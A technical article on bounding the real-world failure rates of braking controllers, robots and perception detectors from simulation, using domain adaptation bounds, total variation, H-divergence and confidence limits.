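# Domain adaptation bounds on real-world failure rates from simulation

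## From a simulated failure rate to a bound on the real one

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning theory that studies systems trained or tested on data from one setting and used in another. Its best-known results show that the error in the second setting is at most the error in the first plus a term for how much the two settings differ. Engineers who test vehicles, robots and perception software in simulators have the same problem, with the simulator as the first setting, the real world as the second, and the failure rate as the error rate.

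Using simulation to bound a real failure rate is attractive because it costs less than real testing. In *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, Reeb, Patel and colleagues at Bosch's AI research centre (2022) write that real testing alone takes about a million runs or more to guarantee a failure rate below one in a million. They want an upper bound rather than a best estimate, because passing a bad system is much worse than rejecting a good one. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses the same problem in robotics, where real evaluations cost far more than simulated ones.

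Suppose engineers run a car's braking controller 1,000 times in a simulator, each time with a different speed, road surface, obstacle and pattern of sensor noise, and it stops the car in time on every run. They still can't put an upper bound of zero on its failure rate on the road, for two unrelated reasons. First, they may have been lucky, since a controller that fails on average once in 500 simulated runs has about a 14% chance of getting through 1,000 without a failure. Second, the simulator differs from the road. A statistical calculation can account for luck, but adding more simulated runs doesn't reduce the error caused by the difference between the simulator and the road.

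### Sampling error inside the simulator

Write p for the controller's true failure rate in the simulator, the share of failures in an endless series of runs. If p equalled some value u, then n independent runs would all succeed with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. Set that probability to a small α, say 0.05, and solve:

u = 1 − α^(1/n)

Any p above u would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the engineers can report p ≤ u at 95% confidence. For 1,000 clean runs, u is 0.00299. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so u is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

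*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small clinical trials. In its example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose hearing. If seven patients take a protective therapy alongside the drug and none loses hearing, the rate under the therapy is below 31% at 90% confidence, though six patients would be slightly too few to reach that confidence.

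The bound for a clean record is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson limit (1934). After k failures in n runs, u is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability α. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the 95% limit from 0.0030 to about 0.0047, and ten failures raise it to about 0.017. The limit is called "exact" because its coverage never drops below the stated confidence, for any true rate and any n. As a result, it is often slightly higher than necessary, which is acceptable in a safety review.

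The bound depends on two conditions that are easy to break. First, the runs must be independent draws from the distribution that defines p. A thousand runs made from fifty road scenes, each repeated with twenty nearly identical random seeds, provide much less information than a thousand independent runs. Second, the test must be able to detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical evidence, gives the 3/n rule but warns that zero detected events do not show an absence of harm, and it tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection was. A simulator that logs collisions but not stops in the middle of a pedestrian crossing will report none of those stops, however many occur.

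### The difference between simulator and world

A million runs without a failure would bring u down to about 0.000003. Now suppose that 2% of real braking happens on ice, that the simulator has no ice in it, and that the controller fails on ice half the time. The real failure rate is then at least 1 in 100, even though p may be exactly zero. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, make the general point using Hoeffding's inequality. This standard tool limits how far an observed error rate strays from the true rate of the distribution that produced the data, but not how far it strays from the rate of any other distribution.

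Some notation makes the missing piece explicit. Let P be the probability law that generates trials in the simulator and Q the law that generates them in deployment. The failure event F is the set of trials that count as failures. Then p = P(F) is the simulated failure rate, which the engineers can estimate cheaply, and q = Q(F) is the real failure rate, which they want. Trivially, q = p + (Q(F) − P(F)). Replace the bracket by the largest such difference over a whole class of events that has F among its members, and the result is the common shape of the bounds in this field:

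q ≤ p + sup |Q(A) − P(A)|

Here sup, the supremum, is in effect the largest value over all A in the class. The quantity added to p is the discrepancy term.

The smallest class that qualifies contains only F. The supremum is then |q − p|, so the bound is q ≤ p + |q − p|. No other class gives a tighter bound, but this one is useless because computing the right-hand side requires knowing q. To measure q, the engineers would have to put the controller on the road and count its failures. If they cannot do that, they need a larger class, which can loosen the bound because adding events can raise the supremum but never lower it.

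Car makers can estimate the resulting quantity from the plentiful unlabelled real data they already have: speeds, distances and camera frames from ordinary driving, with no record of the correct answer or of what this controller would have done. These data are enough to estimate Q(A) for any event A that depends only on inputs, such as "wet road and an obstacle within 20 metres", but not Q(F), because nobody knows which of the recorded inputs belong to F. Using a class of input events wide enough to contain F, wherever it lies, removes the need to identify those inputs.

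This only works if the inputs settle the matter in the same way in both worlds. Write r_P(x) for the probability that a trial with input x fails in the simulator, and r_Q(x) for the same probability on the road. The difference between the two failure rates splits exactly into two parts:

q − p = [average of r_P under Q − average of r_P under P] + average under Q of (r_Q − r_P)

The square bracket concerns how often each input turns up, and the last term concerns what happens when it does. Covariate shift is the assumption that inputs are distributed differently in simulation and the real world, but that each input has the same correct answer or distribution of outcomes in both, which makes the last term zero. Kouw and Loog illustrate it with a survey about overcrowding in a city whose population thins out towards the edge. An interviewer who stands in the main square meets too many people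 from the centre and so records too many complaints. Respondents answer honestly, but people from the centre are overrepresented, so reweighting the sample corrects the estimate.

Simulators can have the opposite defect, which Kouw and Loog call concept shift. If the tyre model has too much grip, a car that approaches an obstacle at 60 km/h from 30 metres stops in the simulator but hits the obstacle on the road. Recording more speeds and distances would not expose the error, because these inputs are the same in both cases. Kouw and Loog state that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled data from the target. For a perception system, covariate shift is often a fair assumption, since a picture of a pedestrian shows a pedestrian whether it is simulated or real. The assumption needs justification for a controller, because its outcomes depend on the physics.

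The assumption also makes some bounds unnecessary. If it holds and the simulator can start from recorded real inputs, engineers can replay those inputs and count the failures, with no need for a discrepancy term. The term matters when replay is impossible or when nobody has the right answers to score against, as with camera frames.

*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) finds the same three terms across most of the literature: the source error, a divergence between the two input distributions, and a term that usually takes at least some labelled target data to estimate. In the classifier-based bounds, this third term is the joint error λ, the smallest sum of simulated and real error that any single classifier achieves. It plays the role of r_Q − r_P in the split above. Reviewers should look for it first, because authors often assume it is small.

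### Distances built from classes of functions

The square bracket compares the averages of a function, r_P, whose values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Events are the special case of functions that equal 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere. So it pays to state the discrepancy for functions in general. An integral probability metric, or IPM, is the largest difference between the averages under P and Q of any function in a chosen class:

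D(P, Q) = sup |average of f under P − average of f under Q|, over all f in the class

If the class contains the 0/1 function of F, then q ≤ p + D(P, Q) follows directly. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) shows that several familiar distances are instances of this definition with different classes. The H-divergence is also an instance, up to a factor of two.

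| Distance | Functions in the class | Is the 0/1 function of F among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation (TV) | All functions with values between 0 and 1, which gives the same number as all events | Always |
| H-divergence | For each classifier h in a chosen set H, the function that is 1 where h outputs 1 and 0 elsewhere; the supremum is then doubled | Only if some h in H marks out F exactly |
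| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | Functions of norm at most 1 in the function space of a kernel, a chosen measure of similarity between trials | Not with the usual smooth kernels |
| Wasserstein distance | Functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance between trials | Only if every failure lies at least one unit away from every success |

Definitions of these distances can differ by a factor of two, which causes mistakes. Total variation in the table is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event, so it never exceeds 1. Sriperumbudur and colleagues and Redko and colleagues both use a version twice that size. The H-divergence is defined with a factor of two, so a bound on q uses half of it. The 0/1 failure function is usually too steep for the classes of functions that define MMD and Wasserstein distance, so a bound based on either distance has to use a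 smoother score in place of failure.

The class for total variation contains F no matter what F is, but total variation cannot be measured from finite samples. Speeds and distances recorded to several decimals never repeat exactly, so the event "this trial is one of those in the real log" has frequency 1 in the real sample and 0 in the simulated one, and the estimate is 1 even when P and Q are identical. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that the empirical estimator of total variation is not consistent, while their estimators for MMD and Wasserstein distance converge to the true values. Reeb and colleagues decline to use total variation for the same reason. The class has to be wide enough to contain F, or a stand-in for it, and narrow enough that a realistic amount of data can estimate the supremum accurately. Much of the disagreement between methods is about how wide to make the class.

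Another family, the f-divergences, includes KL and chi-squared divergence. These are computed from the density ratio, which is how many times more likely a trial is under Q than under P. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that total variation is the only non-trivial distance in both families, so results for one family do not carry over to the other.

### Learning bounds and evaluation bounds

Most of the inequalities in the survey by Redko and colleagues are learning bounds. They hold at once for every model that a training procedure might return, because training picks a model by looking at the data, and a model that suits one sample by chance is exactly the kind that training tends to pick. The protection shows up as a complexity term. In the simplest version, which Kouw and Loog give for training and use under one distribution, the true error exceeds the observed error by at most

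√[(ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

with probability 1 − δ, where |H| is the number of candidate models and n the number of examples. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2 to the power 32 million possible settings, so ln |H| is about 22 million. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the formula allows an excess error of about 105, for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. To bring the excess down to 0.001 takes about 11 trillion examples. Sharper measures of complexity exist and do much better than this crude count, but the term does not go away.

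A safety reviewer usually has an easier task, because the controller is finished and the reviewer won't use the test to choose another. An evaluation bound covers only that one system, so a fresh simulated test set replaces the complexity term. For a single candidate and 1,000 runs, the formula above gives an excess of 0.043. If none of the runs fail, the binomial limit is tighter, at 0.003.

"Fresh" is a strict requirement. If a team tests twenty builds on 1,000 runs each and submits one that had no failures, the 95% limit for that build no longer holds without a correction. Dividing α by twenty restores the 95% confidence but raises the limit from 0.0030 to 0.0060. This correction is a small instance of the complexity term, and here the increase is small enough to accept. The more common danger is omitting the correction, especially when developers have tuned the controller for months against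 the same simulated scenarios.

Fixing the system under test removes the complexity allowance only for p. The discrepancy is a supremum over a class, so estimating it from samples still requires an allowance for the complexity of that class. The two estimates also have to share the permitted error. For an overall confidence of 95%, the engineers might allow 2.5% for p and 2.5% for the discrepancy. Their 1,000 failure-free runs then give q ≤ 0.0037 + D, where D is an upper confidence limit on the discrepancy.

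### Vacuous, non-vacuous, usable

A bound is vacuous if it is 1 or more, since every probability satisfies it, and non-vacuous if it is below 1. A non-vacuous bound of 0.4 on the braking controller's failure rate would rule out very high failure rates but would not justify putting the controller in a car. A usable bound lies below the failure rate that the application tolerates and holds under assumptions that one can defend. Setting D to zero gives the engineers a bound of 0.0037, well under 1 in 100, but they can rely on it only if they can defend the assumption that the simulator and the road are the same.

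A failure rate of 1 in 100 might be acceptable for a robot arm that can pick up what it drops, and 1 in 1,000 for a machine with a person watching. Reeb and colleagues use 1 in a million when they discuss safety-critical products. With no discrepancy between simulation and reality, meeting these targets at 95% confidence requires 299 simulated runs without a failure for the first, 2,995 for the second and about three million for the third, all of which are feasible with enough computing time. A million runs without a failure would support the third target at only 63% confidence.

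The discrepancy term D is much harder to reduce, because it must be smaller than the target on its own. After 1,000 simulated runs without a failure, a target of 1 in 100 allows a D of up to 0.0063. The same runs cannot establish a target of 1 in 1,000 for any D, and even with unlimited simulation that target requires a D below 0.001. The number of real recordings also limits how small a D can be certified. By the same rule of three, an event that is missing from m recorded real trials may still have a probability of about 3/m. If the class includes events that are very rare in the simulator, no estimate from m real trials can therefore certify a D much below 3/m. With 10,000 recordings this limit is 0.0003, which leaves some margin for a target of 1 in 1,000 but is 300 times a target of 1 in a million. For that target, an additive bound requires either millions of real recordings or an assumption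 about D that doesn't come from data. Bounds that multiply p instead of adding to it avoid this particular limit. If no trial is more than ten times as likely on the road as in the simulator, a p below 1 in 10 million is enough, although the factor of ten must then be justified separately.

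## Choosing the trial, the failure event and the level of comparison

The discrepancy term D depends on what the assessor compares. The same simulator can match the world almost perfectly on stopping distances and not at all on speeds recorded twenty times a second. So before estimating anything, an assessor has to decide what one trial is, which trials count as failures, and which feature of a trial to compare between the simulator and the world.

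For the braking controller, a trial could be one approach to an obstacle, a minute of driving or a whole journey, and the failure rate depends on which is chosen. If one minute in 1,000 contains a failure and the minutes are independent, the probability of at least one failure in an hour is 5.8%. The choice of trial also fixes Q, which differs between runs on a dry test track and winter traffic.

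The failure event F needs a definition that applies the same way in simulation and in the real world. A simulator provides the exact gap between car and obstacle, whereas a test car estimates it from sensors. If failure is defined as "came within 10 centimetres", the same motion can therefore count as a failure in one setting but not in the other.

### What the assessor can compare

| Level | What the assessor compares | Source of the real data |
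|---|---|---|
| Sensor frame | Single images or other sensor readings | Recordings from any vehicle with the same sensors |
| Transition | The law of the next state, given the present state and action | Logs from any controller that reaches the same states |
| Rollout | Complete runs of the controller, from start to finish | Real runs of this controller |
| Score | One number per rollout, such as the stopping distance | Real runs of this controller |
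| Pass/fail | Whether the rollout belongs to F | Real runs of this controller |

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) makes a distinction that divides this table into two parts. The "reality gap" is the set of differences between the simulated and real environments, mainly in how states evolve and in sensor readings. The "performance gap" is the difference between one controller's average scores in the two environments. A controller that tolerates the differences can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. A bound on the failure rate only has to cover a performance gap, but data on the reality gap are usually easier to get.

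Common measurements in robotics also compare simulation with reality at different levels. Image-similarity scores compare frames. Replay error compares states after engineers feed the actions from a real run into the simulator. This method needs only logged data, but it does not test the controller's feedback because the replayed actions do not respond to what happens in the simulator. Success rates compare outcomes, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that they do not show where or why a transfer failed. None of these measurements bounds q without a further argument connecting the measurement to F.

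### From frame errors to journey failures

That argument is hardest to supply at the level of frames, because the same error rate per frame can produce very different failure rates per journey. Suppose a pedestrian detector runs 20 times a second and misses 1% of frames. Each journey lasts one minute, or 1,200 frames, with a pedestrian in view throughout, and the car fails if the detector misses the pedestrian in ten frames in a row. If misses are independent, the chance of failure is about 1 in 10¹⁷. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 100 for the whole minute and never misses the others, 1% of journeys fail. If the detector misses 12 frames in a row in every journey and no other frames, every journey fails.

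However the misses cluster, the share of journeys that fail is at most 1,200/10 = 120 times the miss rate per frame, because a journey fails only if the detector misses at least ten of its 1,200 frames. This bound guarantees a journey failure rate below 1 in 1,000 only if the detector misses fewer than about 8 frames in a million.

Improving on this requires knowing how the errors cluster. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports tests in which an autonomous vehicle with modelled perception errors follows another car. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection frequency up to about 75% and then levelled off, while the length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception components, therefore requires an explicit "linking expression" that bounds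 the probability of a dangerous sequence in terms of error patterns in single frames. In its example, a car waiting to turn left repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position, gets that vehicle's speed wrong and turns into its path. The expression can differ between driving conditions, so an assessor may need several.

Whether a perception error causes an accident also depends on the traffic. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) combines perception errors with the frequency of dangerous situations in recorded traffic on German motorways. For example, a false alarm that lasts one second can cause a severe collision at 130 km/h only if the car behind follows within 20 metres. In the road-hazard model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), perception failures hardly affect the accident risk, because they are rare and the driving policy sometimes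 fails even after a correct detection. The policy's failure rate is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. The result depends on the assumed rates. If every missed hazard led to a crash, a miss probability of 1 in a million would double the lower of those two figures.

Another weakness of using frames recorded by other drivers as evidence about a controller is that the controller's own actions affect what its camera records next. If it brakes late, its camera will record more obstacles at close range than appear in the drivers' log.

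### How errors accumulate over a rollout

Comparing transitions accounts for this feedback, but the differences add up over time. Suppose that, for every state and any action the controller takes there, the simulated and real distributions of the next state differ by at most ε in total variation. Suppose also that rollouts have the same initial state distribution in simulation and reality, and that the state includes everything that affects the future.

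Define the overlap of two laws as the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It equals 1 minus their total variation, so each step has an overlap of at least 1 − ε. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the smaller of two such products is at least as large as the product of the smaller factors. Summing over all possible rollouts gives an overlap of at least (1 − ε)ᵀ after T steps, and therefore

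TV(P, Q) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a bound of this form for sequences of observations from random processes, and shows that no smaller bound holds in general. In its example, one process never raises an alarm and the other raises one with probability ε at each step. The equivalent here would be a simulator in which the brakes never fail and a car whose brakes fail with probability ε at each time step, with twenty steps per second.

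At 20 steps a second, a one-minute rollout has T = 1,200, so an ε of 0.001 allows the rollouts to differ by 0.70. Keeping the difference to 0.001 requires an ε of about 8 in 10 million. By the rule of three, ruling out even one unseen event of that probability takes about 3.6 million recorded transitions, or 50 hours of driving. Since ε has to hold at every state, 50 hours would be enough only if all states were alike.

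A tighter proof does little to relax the requirement on the per-step error ε. The traditional argument sums the errors to get Tε, which is 1.2 at ε = 0.001 and therefore vacuous. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use overlap to sharpen a standard result about how model errors affect predicted rewards. They measure the per-step error by a distance twice as large as total variation, so their formulas contain ε/2. Their method makes a vacuous bound non-vacuous when ε is large. At a rollout gap of 0.001, however, the compound formula and the simple sum are almost identical, so the requirement on ε stays the same. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise has to assume that the per-step error is at most the permitted error divided by the number of steps.

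Replacing the worst state with an average can help more. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) includes a proof that adds up the one-step errors along rollouts in the true environment. By the same reasoning, the rollout gap is at most T times the average one-step gap over the states that this controller visits in reality, so states it never reaches don't count. But the target for the average is still 8 in 10 million, and identifying the visited states requires real rollouts.

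### Nearly identical paths with a total variation of 1

A small error in the physics can make even this calculation useless. Suppose the simulator and the road are both deterministic, with a friction coefficient of 0.701 in the simulator and 0.700 on the road. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second stops after 29.08 metres in the simulator and 29.12 metres on the road. After the first twentieth of a second, the two speeds differ by half a millimetre per second, but the event "the speed has exactly the simulated value" has probability 1 in the simulator and 0 on the road. So ε is 1, and the bound is q ≤ p + 1.

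Random disturbances in both the simulation and the real world would make the two harder to distinguish, but realistic disturbances are far too small. If the speed receives Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation at every step in both, that standard deviation must exceed 200 metres per second to bring ε down to 8 in 10 million.

*Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that total variation takes the same value whenever two distributions do not overlap, however close they are. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a model with one slightly wrong constant to argue for the Wasserstein distance instead, which grows with the size of the error.

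### Reducing rollouts to scores

Another remedy is to keep total variation and compare less detail. Every statement about a score, such as "the stopping distance exceeds 25 metres", is also a statement about the rollout that produced it. The events that concern scores are therefore a subset of the events that concern rollouts, and a supremum over a subset cannot be larger. The same holds for the step from scores to outcomes, provided that the score determines whether the rollout failed:

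|q − p| ≤ TV(scores) ≤ TV(rollouts)

This is the data-processing inequality, which holds for total variation and for f-divergences such as KL, whatever rule turns rollouts into scores. It does not hold in general for the Wasserstein distance, because a pass/fail rule can turn a 4-centimetre difference into the difference between a stop and a crash.

In the friction example, suppose the initial speed varies uniformly between 10 and 20 metres per second in both the simulator and the real world, and the obstacle is 25 metres away. The total variation between rollouts is still 1, because the deceleration identifies which of the two a rollout came from. It falls to 0.0014 when only the distributions of stopping distance are compared. The failure rates are 14.57% in the simulator and 14.70% on the road, a difference of 0.0013.

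Bian and Abate interpret total variation (TV) as a guessing game. Someone flips a fair coin to choose between two processes and shows an observer one result from the chosen process. The best possible observer identifies the process with probability ½ + ½TV. That observer would always be right given the full record of a braking run, but would be right 50.07% of the time given only the stopping distance.

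The discrepancy is smaller further down the table, but estimating it requires real scores for this controller. Those scores come only from its real rollouts, so an assessor cannot use the plentiful logs from ordinary driving.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, offer a partial way round this. They evaluate a new controller, trained in simulation, using real rollouts of an older one that already operates safely. They weight each recorded action by the probability that the new controller would choose it divided by the probability that the old one did. They multiply these weights along each rollout and apply them to the recorded costs to estimate the new controller's average real-world cost, from which they derive an upper confidence limit. Neither p nor D appears in this limit, so a poor simulator increases the amount of real data required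 but does not invalidate the guarantee.

The method requires the old controller to choose its actions partly at random, with some chance of choosing any action the new one might choose. The product of the weights must also stay below a known cap, but it can become enormous over long rollouts. If the new controller is 1% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, the product after 1,200 steps is about 150,000. The method therefore suits new controllers that differ little from the old one.

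### Correcting the distribution of scores

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, work at the level of scores from the start. They run a finished controller n times in a simulator with random conditions and record one score per rollout, with higher scores being worse. They then calculate upper confidence limits on the average score, on high percentiles of the score and on the probability of failure, using the Clopper–Pearson limit for the last. They first derive all of these limits assuming that the simulator is exactly right, then work out what happens if it is not.

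They measure the error with the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and assume that it is at most α:

sup [share of simulated costs at or below x − share of real costs at or below x] ≤ α

with the supremum over all thresholds x. This is the general bound of the previous section with a small class of events, namely those of the form "the cost exceeds x". It counts only harmful differences, in which high costs are more common in reality than in simulation.

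Vincent and colleagues first show how much confidence remains if an assessor ignores the error. Suppose a controller fails in 10% of simulated runs and 15% of real ones. With 100 simulated runs, a nominal 95% limit covers the real failure rate only about 68% of the time. With 1,000 runs it almost never does, because the limit settles closer to the simulated rate. They conclude that assessors with an imperfect simulator should use a tight statistical method and add an explicit correction, rather than choose a looser method.

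For the probability of failure, the correction adds α to the Clopper–Pearson upper limit. If 1,000 simulated runs produce no failures and α is 0.05, the real failure rate is at most 0.003 + 0.05, or about 5.3%, with 95% confidence. Unlimited simulation would lower this only to 5%. For percentiles, the correction uses a higher percentile of the simulated results. With the same α, the simulated 95th percentile is an upper bound on the real 90th, but no simulated percentile is high enough to bound the real 95th.

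Researchers tested the corrections on standard simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A second simulation stood in for the real world, with the same deterministic physics but a different amount of random variation in the robot's starting state. For a legged robot called Ant, a run counted as a failure if the torso left its normal range of heights. They calculated limits on the failure rate with α set to 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, estimated the "real" failure rate from 10,000 runs, and repeated each calculation 1,000 times to see how often the limit held. Whenever the failure rates in the two simulations differed by no more than α, the limit held at least as often as guaranteed.

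A test on another robot, Half Cheetah, examined how much confidence the percentile limits keep without a correction. The observed confidence never fell below the level guaranteed by the theory. The guarantee was pessimistic when the "real" starting states varied less than the simulated ones, because the theory counted this change as a possible source of harm when it actually made the limit more reliable.

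These experiments are good evidence that the formulas are correct, but they provide no evidence about the α a physical robot would need, because the two worlds had the same friction, contacts and motors, and the team could measure the "real" failure rate as often as it liked. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that specifying α may be challenging, and suggest relying on past experience or estimating it from simulated and real rollouts.

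The difficulty is greatest when the only score is pass or fail. The class of events is then effectively just F, so α is a bound on the unknown q − p. An assessor who sets α = 0.05 without data has assumed how far q can be from p, and only the sampling error in p remains to be estimated.

With a graded cost, such as stopping distance, α carries information beyond the difference q − p. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the real and simulated distributions at any threshold, so it is at least as large as q − p. Real runs that end safely also help estimate it, because they show whether long stopping distances are more common on the road than in the simulator. The assessor still has to pay for those runs, and showing that α is small takes so many that counting real failures directly may be a better use of the budget.

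## Measuring the gap with classifiers

Assessors who cannot run enough real rollouts can still use unlabelled camera frames, and a company with a fleet of test cars may hold millions of them. Classifier-based bounds, among the earliest results in domain adaptation theory, contain a discrepancy term that assessors can estimate from these frames. The bounds apply to a single yes-or-no classifier, such as a detector that decides whether a frame contains a pedestrian, rather than to the whole car. For this detector, each frame is a trial and each wrong answer is a failure, so p and q are error rates per frame. An assessor must still convert them into failure rates per journey.

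### From disagreements to a bound

Let H be a class of classifiers that includes the detector under test, such as all networks with the same architecture but different weights. The H-divergence is twice the largest difference, for any classifier in H, between how often it answers yes on simulated frames and on real ones:

d_H = 2 sup |P(h = 1) − Q(h = 1)|, over all h in H

The HΔH-divergence makes the same comparison for disagreements between two classifiers:

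d_HΔH = 2 sup |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|, over all h and h′ in H

Disagreements matter because an error is a disagreement between the detector's answer and the correct one. Suppose the simulator draws a shadow under every pedestrian and nowhere else, and half of its frames contain a pedestrian. On the road, half of the frames contain a pedestrian under cloud, with no shadow, and the other half contain a lamp post's shadow and no pedestrian. Let H contain two detectors, one that responds to human shapes and is always right, and one that responds to shadows. Each answers yes on half of the frames both in simulation and on the road, so d_H is 0, even though the shadow detector has p = 0 and q = 1. The HΔH-divergence, however, is 2, its largest possible value, because the two detectors never disagree in simulation and always disagree on the road.

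The bound also involves the best compromise between the two worlds. Let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest sum of simulated error p* and real error q*. That sum is the joint-error term λ. For any detector h in H, the proof takes three steps:

1. If h is wrong on a real frame, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So q ≤ q* + Q(h ≠ h*).
2. The pair h and h* is one of the pairs in the supremum. So Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ P(h ≠ h*) + ½d_HΔH.
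3. If h and h* disagree on a simulated frame, at least one of them is wrong. So P(h ≠ h*) ≤ p + p*.

Substituting each line into the one before gives

q ≤ p + ½d_HΔH + λ

The first and third steps are triangle inequalities, and only the second moves between simulation and the real world. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives this proof. An earlier version in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2007) has d_H in place of ½d_HΔH. In the shadow example λ is 0, so the earlier version gives q ≤ 0 for a detector that is always wrong. *Pseudo-Trilateral Adversarial Training for Domain Adaptive Traversability Prediction* (Chen, Pushp and colleagues, 2023) still lists both forms as upper bounds in designing the training of a robot's terrain-recognition network. A reviewer who sees the d_H version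 should ask for the ½d_HΔH version.

Many perception outputs are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the approach to other losses, such as the gap in metres between two estimates of an obstacle's distance, capped at 50. Their discrepancy distance takes the average loss between two models' outputs under P and under Q, and is the largest difference between these averages for any pair of models in the class. For yes-or-no answers it equals ½d_HΔH. The bound requires a bounded, symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality. This rules out squared error, because the squared error between 10 and 12 metres is 4, while the squared errors between 10 and 11 and between 11 and 12 add up to only 2.

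Mansour and colleagues also replace the compromise h* with two models, the best one in simulation and the best one in reality. Their leftover term is the real loss of the best real model plus the average loss between the two models' predictions on simulated data. Redko and colleagues report that this bound is never larger than the one with λ when the same model is best in both simulation and reality. Estimating the leftover term still requires real labels, as λ does, because it includes a real loss.

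### From a discriminator's error to a number

To estimate the divergence, engineers train a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell simulated frames from real ones. They then test it on frames it has not seen. Let a be the share of real frames that it takes for simulated and b the share of simulated frames that it takes for real. It answers "real" on a share 1 − a of real frames and a share b of simulated ones, so the two probabilities differ by 1 − a − b. With the balanced error e = (a + b)/2, the difference is

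1 − 2e

If the discriminator is the best one in H, this is half the H-divergence. To get the half-divergence in the bound, the search must cover every discriminator of the form "h and h′ disagree", where h and h′ are both in H.

A discriminator with error e adds at least 1 − 2e to the bound, so one with 5% error adds at least 0.90 and one with 45% error still adds at least 0.10. To keep the term to 0.001, even the best discriminator must have an error of at least 49.95%, which means it sorts no more than 5,005 of every 10,000 frames correctly. A network given whole images can tell simulated frames from real ones by their sensor noise, lens blur or compression patterns, even if none of these affects the pedestrian detector. Showing that just one discriminator, fixed in advance, is this close to guessing takes about 1.35 million independent test frames each from simulation and the real world.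 That is the number needed to bring the 95% upper limit on 1 − 2e down to 0.001 if the measured error is exactly 50%, and consecutive video frames are not independent.

In 2007, Ben-David and colleagues measured the divergence for a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and used on biomedical abstracts. They used 500,000 unlabelled words from each source for the discriminator and compared three sets of features: the original 3 million yes-or-no features, 200 random combinations of these, and 200 combinations chosen by a method for matching words across the two sources. The discriminator errors below are calculated from their published divergences. The training loss is a smooth substitute for the error rate on the newspaper text.

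| Features | Training loss | Discriminator error e | 1 − 2e | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3 million | 0.003 | 5.1% | 0.898 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations | 0.254 | 44.4% | 0.112 | 56.1% |
| 200 matched combinations | 0.070 | 44.7% | 0.106 | 21.6% |

Features that made it hard to tell which domain an example came from gave both the best result and the worst, so a low divergence means little unless the training loss is also low. The sum of the two also isn't an upper bound on the error. For the random combinations, the training loss plus the full H-divergence is 0.477, less than the actual error of 0.561. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the loss is only a substitute for the error rate and the sum leaves out λ, but it shows that adding up only the terms that are easy to compute can underestimate the error.

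In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to separate positive from negative product reviews, with clothing reviews as the target. Divergence estimates from a linear discriminator correlated well with the loss after transfer. For books and DVDs, however, the divergence estimate alone was well above ½, the error rate of tossing a coin. They present the curves as a guide to how the error changes, not as predictions of its value.

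Their bound also includes an allowance for estimating the divergence from m unlabelled examples per source:

4√[(2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

Here d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Ben-David and colleagues leave the allowance out of their curves because the unlabelled sample is large. With their d of 1,601 and 5,000 to 6,000 reviews per product type, however, the allowance is between 9 and 10 at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 1.5 trillion examples from each source. Even a class with a VC dimension of 1 would need about 730 million. Formulas that adapt to the data, such as the one Mansour and colleagues use, are usually tighter, but an allowance of 9 or 10 would have to shrink a great deal to become negligible.

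### Why the estimate can be too low

Imperfect training is a worse problem than sampling error. The bound contains a supremum over all discriminators of a given form, but training finds only one of them. If the best one has an error of 5% but training stops at one with 40%, the engineers add 0.20 to the bound when they should add 0.90. A training run that fails completely gives an error of 50% and an apparent gap of zero.

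A trained discriminator gives a lower bound on the divergence, but an upper bound on q requires an upper bound on the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues state that their estimate is a lower bound on the empirical H-divergence, which is in turn a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence. They add that computing a valid upper bound is intractable for linear classifiers, because finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is hard in general. We should not expect it to be easier for neural networks.

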